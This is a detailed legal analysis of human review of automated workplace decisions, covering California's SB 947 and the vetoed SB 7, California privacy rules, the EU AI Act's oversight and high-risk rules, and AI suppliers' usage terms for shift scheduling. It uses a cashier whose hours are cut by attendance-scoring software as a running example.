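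SB 947 sets no standard for the reviewer's training, authority or time. When the employer tells the employee about the decision, it must give her a separate written notice in plain language stating that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. The employer must therefore complete the review before telling her about the decision. The notice must also name someone she can contact and state that the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights.

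She can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used. The law sets no deadline for providing it and gives her no right to make the employer reconsider. If the description reveals a mistake, she can point it out to the contact person or complain to the state's Labor Commissioner.

### Penalties and enforcement

The civil penalty is $500 per violation, which is less than a week's pay ($600) for a dismissed employee who worked 30 hours a week at $20 an hour. If an employer dismissed 100 people with neither corroboration nor notice, and each omission counted as a separate violation, it would owe $100,000.

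The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, and a court can add punitive damages, an injunction and legal fees. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version let workers themselves sue for damages and required the Commissioner to enforce the law. The legislature removed the workers' right to sue and made the Commissioner's enforcement optional. Employees might still recover penalties through California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets them sue on the state's behalf over many breaches of the Labor Code, but SB 947 doesn't mention that act.

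### What SB 7 would have added

The vetoed bill, SB 7, would have regulated "employment-related decisions". According to the enrolled text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), these included decisions that materially affected work hours, work schedules, assignment of work and productivity requirements. Employers would have had to tell workers about any system used for such decisions at least 30 days before introducing it.

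| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| **People protected** | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| **Hours, schedules and assignment of work** | Notice before use; customer ratings could not be the main input | No specific rule |
| **Discipline and dismissal** | A person reviews the output and any other relevant information | A person must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use an output that fails the check |
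| **The worker's data** | A copy of the latest 12 months, once a year | A description, with no yearly limit |

SB 7 would have required human review only of discipline, termination and deactivation decisions, not of schedules. SB 947 initially covered the same kinds of decision, but it is stricter about what happens when the reviewer finds an output to be wrong. SB 7 would have required the reviewer to look at the evidence but did not expressly bar the employer from using that output.

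Workers lost useful information when Newsom vetoed SB 7. The bill's notice would have described any quota that an automated system set or measured, the possible penalty for missing it, and whether the quota could change. For example, if cashiers could be disciplined for missing a target of 70 transactions an hour, they would have learned of the target, the possible discipline, and whether the target could change. They would have had no right to refuse the target or to have a person reconsider it.

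In his veto message, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" even for harmless tools. He also opposed the restriction on customer ratings, because employers might use the ratings to reward good work. Elletson (2025) reported in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom first wanted to see how well the state's forthcoming privacy regulations worked. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, disagreed but promised a new proposal for 2026.

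He dropped the advance notice and the rule on customer ratings from the new bill. Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed it in June, saying it regulated low-risk tools and wasn't tailored to cases in which employers relied on software alone to discipline or fire someone. The final text addresses much of that objection. By then the legislature had also removed the definition that mentioned hours and schedules, along with a ban on basing employment decisions on predictions of a worker's behaviour.

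Unions and their allies cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers. Of those, 20% (about 12% of all managers surveyed) let it make final decisions without human input. The figure includes decisions on raises as well as dismissals, so it doesn't measure how many employers will have to change how they fire people.

### Privacy regulations and the assignment of work

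California's privacy regulations treat employees as consumers and cover the decisions that SB 947 leaves out. They apply to software that uses personal information to make a "significant decision", and Fisher Phillips lists allocating or assigning work among the employment decisions that count. Littler notes that the regulations bind businesses that have annual revenue above $26.6 million or process large volumes of personal data, so many small shops and all non-profit organisations are exempt.

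Businesses that already use such software have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on notice, opt-out and access. They have until the end of 2027 to complete the required risk assessment for processing that began before 2026.

Before using the software, a business must explain what the software is for, what kind of output it produces and how much people are involved in the decision. Afterwards, a worker can ask how the business processed her information and what role the output played in the decision. She can also opt out of the automated decision, and the business must offer at least two ways to do so.

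A business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. A large employer that uses software to dismiss workers would therefore have to offer either the opt-out or the appeal. Either way, it would also have to comply with SB 947, which prohibits dismissal by software alone.

Under a separate exception, a business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it uses the software solely to allocate work or set pay and the software works for that purpose, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* adds that the use must not result in unlawful discrimination.

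Employers have a good reason not to let workers opt out of scheduling software. If 12 of a supermarket's 60 workers opted out, a manager would have to write their shifts by hand while the software scheduled the other 48 from the same limited hours. Appeals would be much easier to handle, since each concerns a single result. But under the regulations, an appeal is only an alternative to the opt-out, so an employer that doesn't have to offer the opt-out doesn't have to offer an appeal either.

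The California Privacy Protection Agency confirms that these duties cover only decisions made without human involvement. A large retailer can therefore lawfully schedule shifts either by properly involving a manager or by letting the software decide and informing the workers. Either way, these regulations give a worker who loses a shift no right to have a person review the decision.

### A worker whose hours fall to four

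Suppose a cashier in California usually works 28 hours a week at $20 an hour. Her shop's software scores her on punctuality and speed, and her score drops from 81 to 58 after several late arrivals. Over the next three weeks, the software cuts her hours to 20, then 12, then 4, where they stay. No manager has looked at the score, and no one has warned or dismissed her, but her weekly pay has fallen from $560 to $80.

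If the decision counts as discipline, the employer has broken SB 947 by relying solely on the software. If it is ordinary scheduling, the law's rules on human review don't apply.

The cut in her hours is arguably discipline, because she lost most of her pay for being late. She would lose 28 hours once in a one-week unpaid suspension, but she loses 24 hours every week under this cut. It would be odd if the employer needed a person to approve the suspension but not the larger loss. The law's ban on retaliation treats suspension and demotion as ways of punishing an employee. California courts also tend to read employment laws broadly in favour of the workers they protect, and a narrow reading would let an employer get rid of people by keeping them on the payroll with no shifts.

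She could also argue that the cut amounts to a termination. California law sometimes treats a resignation as a dismissal when the employer has made working conditions intolerable. If she quits because she can't live on $80 a week, her lawyer could try to extend that doctrine to SB 947, though the test is demanding.

The employer's best evidence is the wording of the bills. SB 7 and the June version of SB 947 both listed "work hours" and "work schedule" separately from "discipline". The legislature then deleted the list and kept only discipline and termination. A court could infer that it meant to exclude scheduling. The employer can also argue that nobody accused the cashier of misconduct, that the shop has a fixed number of hours to distribute, and that giving more of them to punctual workers is a normal business decision. If every reduction after a low score were discipline, a supermarket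 where ten workers a week lost hours this way would have to carry out 520 reviews and send 520 notices a year.

The deletion of the list gives a court little help in deciding whether a severe cut in hours can be a form of discipline. Neither earlier version used the list to determine when human review was required. Both had a separate rule for discipline, termination and deactivation, so deleting the list removed other duties and restrictions. Items on the list also overlapped, since a promotion usually changes someone's compensation too.

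The workload argument is better, but it supports a threshold and not a general exemption. How the software uses the score should matter a great deal:

| What the software does | Is it discipline? |
|---|---|
| Cuts everyone's hours by 15% because sales are down | No. Her score has no effect. |
| Gives the busiest shifts to the fastest cashiers, so she loses three hours | Probably not. It matches workers to tasks, and the loss is small. |
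| Cuts anyone below 60 to four hours until the score recovers | Probably yes. It works like a suspension for poor conduct. |

The cashier's case is closest to the last row, where the argument that she was disciplined seems stronger, but evidence could still change the answer. If the vendor's manual describes the threshold as "corrective action", the employer will struggle to call it scheduling. If only early shifts were left and her late arrivals made her unavailable for them, the employer has an explanation unrelated to punishment.

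She will have trouble proving her case. The employer has to justify itself only after someone shows that it used the system to make a disciplinary decision, and the two sides dispute that. Because the shop doesn't regard the cut as discipline, it will not have sent her the notice that would tell her about the score.

Pay raises the same difficulty. The Assembly committee's analysis reports that AI cameras in a company's delivery vans penalised drivers when other cars cut them off, and some drivers wrongly lost a bonus. A driver could call the lost bonus a fine for bad driving, while the company could say she hadn't earned it.

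Even if the cashier wins, SB 947 may not restore her hours. The reviewer has to check whether the score is supported, and she was late. The law doesn't require the penalty to be proportionate, so the employer could corroborate the score, send the notice and leave her at four hours.

Her position is better if some of the absences or late arrivals were legally protected, for instance because she was using paid sick leave. SB 947 forbids employers to use automated systems to violate employment law, and that ban isn't limited to discipline. A neighbouring provision prohibits using a system to "predict and take" adverse action against workers for exercising their rights, but an employer could argue that a score that merely counts past absences doesn't predict anything. SB 7 had broader wording and would have prohibited using a system to "predict, or take adverse action against" those workers.

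If the shop is large enough for the privacy regulations to apply, she can at least ask how the software used her data. Her right to opt out or appeal to a person may depend on the same dispute, because the exception covers software used solely to allocate work, and a tool that withholds shifts as a punishment arguably does more than allocate work.

### Other states and federal law

Before SB 947 was signed, McNerney's office said in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) that the bill would be the first law of its kind in the country. The best-known rules elsewhere address discrimination and do not require human review. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI for decisions such as hiring, discipline and discharge, and has prohibited uses that discriminate. New York City requires a bias audit before employers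 use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, is broader. As enacted, it lets people appeal adverse employment decisions in which an AI system was a substantial factor, and the appeal must include human review if technically feasible. The California cashier would have had a better argument under that wording, because she would need to show a significant effect on her employment but not that her employer was punishing her. Colorado's legislature postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 to give itself time to revise it. Employers there should check the current text and start date before relying on the 2024 version. The state's older privacy law excludes people acting as employees or job applicants, so workers can't rely on it instead.

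The federal government has tried to limit such state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also criticised Colorado's law and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with rules the administration considers burdensome.

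An executive order can't repeal a state law; only Congress or a court can displace one. California enacted SB 947 nine months after the order. The law exempts systems that employers need to comply with certain federal rules or contracts on aircraft, defence and space.

A court challenge to SB 947 would face a difficulty because the law regulates how employers discipline workers, which states have long governed, and places no duty on AI developers. Congress could still override the law with a sufficiently broad statute. Whether that left workers worse off would depend on what Congress put in its place. A federal bill introduced in 2023, the No Robot Bosses Act, would have required human oversight of automated employment decisions nationwide, but it expired without a vote.

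## Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Unlike California's SB 947, the EU AI Act places duties on the makers of workplace software as well as on the employers that use it. Both sets of duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, which include software that ranks workers for shifts by their past behaviour. The maker must design such a system so that people can oversee it, and the employer must assign capable people to do so. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

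Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organization that uses it. For scheduling software, the provider is usually the vendor and the deployer is the shop or factory.

### What the provider must build

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when something goes wrong;
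- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when other evidence shows it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output in a particular case;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state.

Providers have to enable these forms of oversight only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, which leaves them some freedom. For shift software, a sensible design would show managers the absences behind an attendance score and let them change one worker's shift without rebuilding the whole rota. A "safe state" is harder to define for a rota than for a machine, but it could mean that last week's rota stays in force until someone writes a new one.

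Article 14 does not require a person to approve each output. A supermarket could let software publish all 300 of its weekly shift assignments without prior approval, as long as a trained manager monitors the results, can change any shift and can stop the system. Article 22 of the GDPR might still restrict this, because nobody would have taken part in the decisions. The AI Act requires confirmation of individual outputs only when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The deployer then generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act has no such rule for employment.

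### What the employer must do

Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to believe the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

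The Act doesn't define "support". A court could read it to include enough time, which a manager with four seconds to review each shift would not have. Unlike the platform directive, the Act doesn't expressly protect overseers from reprisals, though an employer that punishes a manager for overriding the system can hardly claim to have given her authority.

Either the vendor or the employer can make the other's oversight efforts useless. Even a well-trained manager can't check a score if the vendor's software hides the absences it is based on. If the vendor provides a working override function but head office tells managers not to use it, the employer is at fault.

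Before using a high-risk system at work, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. This duty doesn't give anyone a veto or a right to negotiate. Under the Act, member states may pass laws that protect workers better, and may encourage or allow collective agreements that do so.

Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two, so a retail chain in this category with a turnover of €20 million would face a fine of at most €600,000.

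### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation of a decision that a deployer based on a high-risk system's output. The right applies if the decision had a legal or similarly significant effect on her and she considers that it harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give her a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

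The words "on the basis of" cover decisions a manager made with the software's help. Therefore, the cashier who lost her Friday shift every week for six months could ask for an explanation even if her manager had read and approved each rota. She might learn that the software ranked her eighth of twelve because of her attendance score and that the manager kept that order.

Article 86 would not give her a right to have anyone reconsider the ranking. It sets no deadline, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The explanation would mainly help her prepare a claim under another law, for example if it revealed that the score counted sick leave.

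### Which workplace systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 4(a) covers recruitment. Point 4(b) covers people who already have work, including self-employed people on platforms, and applies to systems intended for any of these purposes:

- making decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, promotion or termination;
- allocating tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics";
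- monitoring and evaluating people's performance and behaviour.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the terms of a working relationship include pay, working time arrangements, leave and rest periods, but a decision about them has to be significant to count. Refusing a leave request counts, and so does a significant change to someone's regular hours. Moving a lunch break within a shift doesn't count if the worker's total break time stays the same.

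For task allocation, the draft distinguishes criteria about the worker herself, such as punctuality, response times and customer ratings, from external facts that determine whether she can do the task, such as availability, a forklift permit and distance from a delivery address. These facts no longer count as external if the employer uses them as a stand-in for something like nationality or ethnicity.

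The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year. No final version appears to be out yet, so the examples could still change. The Commission acknowledges that even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

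### The draft's examples on shifts and tasks

In one example, which closely resembles the shop in earlier sections, a retail or logistics company uses AI to assign shifts, rest periods and on-call time. The software ranks workers for each slot using their punctuality, missed shifts, how often they accept or decline offers, and ratings from customers and managers. The best performers get the most important shifts. Lower-ranked workers get less important shifts, and possibly fewer of them, along with lower variable pay and less predictable hours. Anyone who declines a "priority offer" drops in the ranking.

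The Commission classifies this scheduler as high-risk because it evaluates workers' behaviour and assigns work on that basis. The shop's attendance ranking does the same using a single criterion, so it would very probably be high-risk too if the software counts as AI.

The draft's other examples on scheduling and the allocation of work fall on both sides of the line.

| System | What determines the result | Classification in the draft |
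|---|---|---|
| Law firm's tool for distributing client work | Billed hours, turnaround times, speed of answering emails, voluntary activities | High-risk |
| Delivery platform that withholds time slots | Acceptance rates and response times | High-risk |
| Company's ranking of outside lawyers | Response times and ratings | High-risk |
| Government tool that assigns teachers or doctors to posts | Test scores, location preferences, vacancies, seniority | High-risk |
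| Task allocation by objective criteria | Availability that workers entered, or a required permit | Not high-risk |
| Assignment of deliveries to the nearest worker | Distance | Generally not high-risk |
| Advice to couriers on where demand will be high | Weather, past orders, traffic | Not high-risk |
| Desk-booking tool | Reservations and free desks | Not high-risk |
| Monthly attendance report for managers | Entries in the timekeeping system | Exempt |
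| Tool that arranges job interviews | Calendars and candidates' availability | Exempt |

The advice to couriers falls outside the category only because they can ignore it without consequences. The platform keeps no record of who followed the advice and does not offer less work to those who didn't. If the platform started to reward compliance, it would be allocating work based on behaviour, and the advice would fall within the category.

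Seniority is harder to classify. Many collective agreements let the longest-serving workers choose their shifts first. Length of service is neither behaviour nor an external obstacle to doing the task, and it often correlates with age, a protected characteristic under EU discrimination law. The government example lists seniority among several inputs and bases the classification on the tool's effect on careers and working conditions, so it doesn't show how the Commission would treat a rota based on seniority alone.

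None of the employment examples covers a staffing level or a production schedule. The high-risk ones all produce a result for a particular person, such as a shift, a case, a post or a rate of pay. But a vendor can't avoid the rules just by selling the forecast, the ranking and the assignment as separate modules. If their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals, the draft treats them as one system and excludes only components that are genuinely separable. It doesn't say whether a demand forecast is separable from the scheduler that uses it.

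### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that falls under Annex III but does not materially influence decisions. The system must meet one of four conditions, which the European Commission wants authorities to interpret narrowly. Most examples in its draft involve schools, visas and public benefits, but the conditions can apply to rotas as follows.

Software that turns workers' emails about their availability into a table would probably qualify as performing a narrow procedural task. It would no longer qualify if it also marked some requests as more deserving than others.

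**Improving finished human work.** The draft accepts tools that point out errors in completed work, such as software that flags a missing first-aider or a rest period that is too short in a rota a manager has written. If the software proposed a substantially different rota, it would be replacing the manager's work and would lose the exemption.

Software that detects patterns in past decisions could compare old rotas and report that workers returning from sick leave got fewer Friday shifts. A person would have to examine that finding properly before anyone changed a decision because of it.

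A tool performs a preparatory task if, for example, it retrieves the working-time rules that apply to a particular shift. Proposing who should work the shift is more than preparatory, because a specific recommendation is already part of the decision.

Providers assess for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can demand the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid its duties.

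### Why profiling defeats the exemption

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something personal about someone, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour.

The shop's attendance score meets this definition because the system processes the worker's clock-in records to assess how reliable she is. Once the total is used to judge her, the vendor can't successfully argue that adding up absences is a narrow procedural task.

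Sorting people by a known fact, such as age or height, isn't necessarily profiling. The monthly attendance report in the table is exempt because it only arranges what employees entered and leaves the evaluation to managers. If the vendor added a red flag for everyone below 90% attendance, the report would probably become profiling, even though the data would be the same.

Software that audits decisions can also fall outside the exemption if it profiles people. In one of the draft's examples, a tool that checks hiring decisions for unusual patterns cannot use the exemption because it also profiles the recruiters by evaluating their personal characteristics. A tool that looks for unfair rotas should therefore assess the rotas without scoring the managers who wrote them.

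The strict rule makes sense because a score can bring a judgment about someone into a decision even when the software's task looks trivial. It also means authorities don't have to argue case by case about how much a manager relied on the score. The drawback is that the rule treats a crude punctuality count in a small shop the same as a large platform's behavioural ranking.

### When an employer becomes the provider

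Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under Article 25, an employer that uses the system for another purpose can become responsible for the provider's duties. For example, a vendor might sell a tool that assigns shifts by availability and skills, and a shop might feed attendance scores into it to decide who gets Friday shifts. This changes the tool's purpose and makes it high-risk, so the shop may have to meet the design requirements of Article 14 itself, which few shops could do.

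General-purpose chatbots raise a similar issue, since a manager can paste in a staff list and ask who deserves the best shifts. According to the European Commission, a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. If the provider clearly excludes them everywhere, a shop that still uses the chatbot to rank its staff risks becoming the provider under the Act.

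### A manager's signature does not change the class

According to the European Commission, a system's class depends on what its provider intends it to do, so a scheduler does not become merely advisory because a manager signs every rota. "Making decisions" includes cases in which a person formally decides but relies significantly on the system's output. The provider cannot change the system's class by adding a human approval step to its instructions.

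The structure of the Act supports the reading that human oversight does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If that oversight took a system out of the category, every provider that complied with this requirement would be exempt from it, and from the rules on data quality, accuracy and documentation.

Unlike the AI Act, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement. A shop whose manager carefully reviews each attendance-based rota would probably fall outside Article 22 but still have duties under the AI Act. Those duties would help workers even though a person decides, since a careful manager who sees only a faulty score will often repeat the error.

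Human involvement can still matter to the exemption if it shows that the software's task is minor. The software has little influence when it only checks for errors in a rota the manager has already written. But if the software writes the rota, the manager's review is oversight of a system that may well be high-risk.

### Whether the Act sweeps in ordinary rota tools

Employers can reply that this approach covers ordinary software. Shops have long given important shifts to reliable people, and a program that does the same from clock-in data may be no more dangerous than a manager who does it from memory. If a manager's approval doesn't change the system's risk class, employers may also ask what they gain from involving her.

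The Act covers rota tools only if they count as AI. Its definition requires a system to infer from its input how to generate an output, so a simple spreadsheet falls outside it. It is less certain whether mathematical optimisation counts. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, added a list of technology codes for the bodies that certify AI systems, including one for "AI systems based on search and optimisation". Some optimisers can therefore count as AI, though the code doesn't mean that all do.

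The draft also excludes tools that assign tasks only by availability and required qualifications. This exclusion addresses much of the complaint, because an employer can choose such a tool or switch off the attendance score.

The draft does not fully settle whether AI schedulers are high-risk. It says that a task-allocation system falls outside point 4(b) if it relies only on objective criteria. Elsewhere it says that a significant change to regular working hours is a decision about the terms of work, which makes a system high-risk whatever criteria it uses. These passages seem to conflict when, for example, a scheduler that uses only availability cuts a student's hours from 20 a week to 10 because the student can no longer work weekends. If the second passage prevails, almost any AI scheduler that can change people's regular hours might be high-risk. The Commission should clarify which passage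 applies to rotas.

The Act's wording also gives employers an argument about monitoring. The Act refers to systems that "monitor and evaluate" workers, which under the draft means monitoring or evaluating. But the Act also refers to "monitoring and detecting" prohibited behaviour by students during exams, and there, under the same draft, a system must do both. An employer whose software observes workers without judging them could fairly ask for the same reading. The draft does exclude systems that employers use solely to meet legal obligations, and this exclusion may cover basic time recording.

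The employers' case is weak for software that scores behaviour. A manager with a good memory knows that one absence was for a funeral, but scoring software can repeat the same error every week in every branch that uses it. An employer using such software must train an overseer, inform the staff and keep logs, which even a shop with twelve workers can manage. The vendor must do most of the technical work and can spread the cost over many customers, though it will probably pass that cost on in the price.

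### What the 2026 amendment changed

The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for high-risk systems would have started, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The legislators said they delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards that providers need were late, as were many of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for workplace systems under Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices or toys.

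The amendment left the wording of Articles 6(3), 14, 26 and 86 and of Annex III unchanged. It reduced the information providers must enter in the EU database when they claim the exemption, and it weakened the general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of understanding. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be competent and trained.

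The right to an explanation under Article 86 is outside the postponed part of the Act and formally applies from 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Until then, a worker who asks for an explanation will probably be told that no system is legally high-risk yet. She may be able to get similar information under the GDPR.

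Systems already on the market when the rules start have to comply only after a significant change in their design. According to the amendment's preamble, this exemption covers a type and model of system, including copies sold later. If a vendor first sells a scheduler in March 2027, a supermarket could install the unchanged product in 2029 without having any duties under Article 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but private employers have no final date.

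Vendors therefore have a reason to release products before December 2027 and to describe later updates as minor. Adding an attendance score to a scheduler that previously used only availability would surely be a significant change. It is much less clear whether retraining the same ranking model on new data every month would count, and scheduling software often changes this way.

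## Human review required by contract: AI suppliers' terms and collective agreements

Contracts already require some of the human oversight that the AI Act will require of employers from December 2027. AI model suppliers require their customers to have a person check certain decisions, including those about employment. Works councils and unions negotiate their own rules with employers, and some of these rules cover the hours and workload of a whole group of workers.

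### What four AI suppliers require

Unlike OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic mentions shifts in its terms. Its *Usage Policy*, which applies to everyone who uses its Claude models, lists employment among 11 high-risk areas and includes "setting or changing shifts, hours, or pay". Before anyone acts on Claude's recommendation, someone with relevant training or experience and the authority to change it must meaningfully review it. An experienced shop manager would qualify to review a rota, but could hardly review 300 shifts meaningfully in 20 minutes. The employer must also tell the workers concerned that AI produced the recommendation.

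These rules took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), an article by the law firm Marks & Clerk. The previous version probably did not cover an employer's internal rota tool, because Anthropic's 2025 *Usage Policy Update* explained that the human review requirement applied only to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review", and employment is one of those areas. The ban applies only if the action materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or "other consequential interests". Losing one five-hour shift may not meet that test, but losing a quarter of one's hours for six months surely does. An employer can't tell in advance which lost shift will be the first of many,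 so it is safest to review them all. OpenAI doesn't specify who may do the review or what they must look at.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also names employment, but its wording is weaker. It prohibits automated decisions made without "human supervision", and merely monitoring the running system might count as supervision. The prohibition also covers only decisions with a "material detrimental impact on individual rights". A cashier whose contract guarantees no hours has no right to her Friday shift, so her employer could argue that the prohibition doesn't apply if she loses it.

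The April 2025 version of Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* bars applications from making decisions without "appropriate human oversight" if they may have a consequential impact on, among other things, someone's financial position or employment opportunities. This test applies to the application rather than to each decision, so a scheduler that can cut people's income probably meets it even in a week when nobody loses a shift. Customers who build systems that act with little or no human intervention must also give people the means to monitor those systems, spot anomalies and intervene.

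None of the four suppliers now limits the duty to consumer-facing products.

| Supplier | What triggers the duty | What a person must do | Does it cover an internal rota tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | A recommendation on someone's shifts, hours or pay | Review it meaningfully before use, with authority to change it | Yes, unless the model only applies a fixed rule |
| **OpenAI** | An automated action that materially affects someone | Review it | Yes, if the effect on the worker is material |
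| **Google** | An automated decision that materially harms someone's rights | Supervise | Doubtful where workers have no guaranteed hours |
| **Microsoft** | An application that may have a consequential impact on someone | Exercise appropriate oversight | Probably |

Some attendance rankings may break these terms even if a manager reviews every result. OpenAI bans evaluating or classifying people based on their "social behavior" or "personal traits", and gives profiling as an example. Microsoft bans predictive profiling that leads to unfavourable treatment. Read literally, both bans cover using a score to predict who will be late and give those workers fewer shifts. OpenAI is unlikely to have meant to forbid all assessment of employees, since it allows employment decisions that a person reviews. Still, an employer that wants to use such a score should first get its supplier's view in writing.

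Many rota programs don't use a model from any of these companies. If a vendor wrote its own optimiser and runs it on its own servers, no AI supplier's terms apply, even though the effect on the twelve workers in the shop may be the same.

### Fixed rules and decisions about groups

Anthropic's human review requirement has two exclusions that matter a great deal for scheduling. One is for applying a fixed rule where the model "exercises no judgment about the individual". For example, if a shop always gives Friday shifts to the longest-serving workers who are available, Claude can fill in the rota without review. But if two workers started on the same day and Claude chooses between them, it has exercised judgment and a person must check the choice.

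The other exclusion is for business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual. Head office could therefore let Claude raise the target from 60 to 70 transactions per cashier, and the factory could let it move an order to Saturday, both without review. If Claude also controlled machinery that could injure someone, a qualified person would have to be able to watch the machinery and stop it, but no one would have to review the decision that makes the crew work on Saturday.

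OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also word their human review rules in terms of effects on a person. Microsoft separately forbids uses that harm "individuals, organizations, or society". This could cover scheduling that leaves a hospital ward dangerously understaffed, but the rule is too general to establish how many nurses the hospital must schedule.

In a very small team, a decision about staffing levels can amount to a decision about one person. If a shop employs one pharmacist on Sundays and Claude recommends having none, everyone knows who will lose the work, even though the recommendation names nobody. Treating that as a decision about no specific individual would be hard to defend.

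Anthropic also exempts from human review results that are wholly favourable to the person, such as paying an insurance claim. The exemption doesn't cover employment, so a person must review Claude's recommendation even when it gives a worker more hours. This makes sense for a rota, because the worker may not want the extra shift, or it may be taken from a colleague.

### Why the affected worker usually cannot enforce the term

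The supplier enforces its own terms. Anthropic may warn a customer or limit, suspend or end its access to the service. Microsoft may withdraw access at its "sole discretion". The worker has no contract with either company, so she normally can't sue for breach.

Some legal systems let people outside a contract enforce a term that was meant to benefit them. A worker could point out that Anthropic describes its high-risk requirements as "meant to protect individuals". But commercial contracts often exclude such claims, and courts are generally reluctant to assume that two companies intended to give rights to everyone their dealings affect. The worker may also not know whose terms to read, since Anthropic lets the employer disclose the use of AI without naming Anthropic or Claude.

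She can report the employer to the supplier if she finds out. The supplier would struggle to establish what happened, because it may have a record of the staff list and the proposed rota but not of what the manager did with them. A missing review is much harder for a supplier to detect than a request for malicious code.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. These totals cover breaches of all its policies and predate the rule on shifts. They are evidence that Anthropic enforces its terms on a large scale, but not that it checks rotas. Marks & Clerk ask whether contractual terms are a sufficient remedy without government regulation and enforcement.

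Even successful enforcement wouldn't give the worker her shift back. If the supplier cut off a software vendor, every shop that used the vendor's product could lose its scheduling tool, including shops whose managers review each rota properly. Suppliers also compete for vendors' business, so they have a reason to be patient with a large one.

The terms may have more influence before anything goes wrong, because a vendor that could lose access to the model has a reason to build an approval screen and show the manager the facts behind each assignment. But suppliers can change the terms at any time. OpenAI has logged 13 updates since March 2021, and Anthropic could again limit its review requirement to consumer-facing outputs without asking the workers who benefit from the current wording.

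A union could make such a term enforceable by including it in the collective agreement with the employer. If the agreement required a qualified person to review every AI recommendation on shifts, a worker or her union could use the ordinary grievance procedure when the employer skipped that review. The duty would still apply if the employer changed suppliers.

### Working hours and monitoring under German codetermination

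German works councils have a much stronger position than an outsider to a software contract. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, employers need their agreement on certain subjects, a right known as codetermination. Three of these subjects bear directly on scheduling:

- when daily work and breaks start and end, and how working time is spread over the week;
- temporary reductions or extensions of normal working hours;
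- the introduction and use of technical devices that monitor workers' behaviour or performance.

The Federal Labour Court reads the first subject to include assigning particular workers to shifts, and the third to include any device capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends to use it for. A scheduler that records punctuality therefore requires agreement, whether or not it uses AI, even if the employer promises never to look at the records.

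If the employer and the works council can't agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. They appoint equal numbers of members and choose an impartial chair, and a labour court appoints the chair if they can't settle on one. The members first vote without the chair. If there is no majority, they discuss the matter further and vote again with the chair. The committee's decision replaces the missing agreement and binds both sides, although either can ask a labour court to review it. The employer pays for the procedure.

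Until the employer and the council agree or the committee decides, the employer generally may not go ahead, and the council can ask a court to stop the employer. The council can delay a system but can't block it forever, because the committee may approve it with conditions. For example, the committee might allow an attendance score for planning training but not for ranking workers for shifts.

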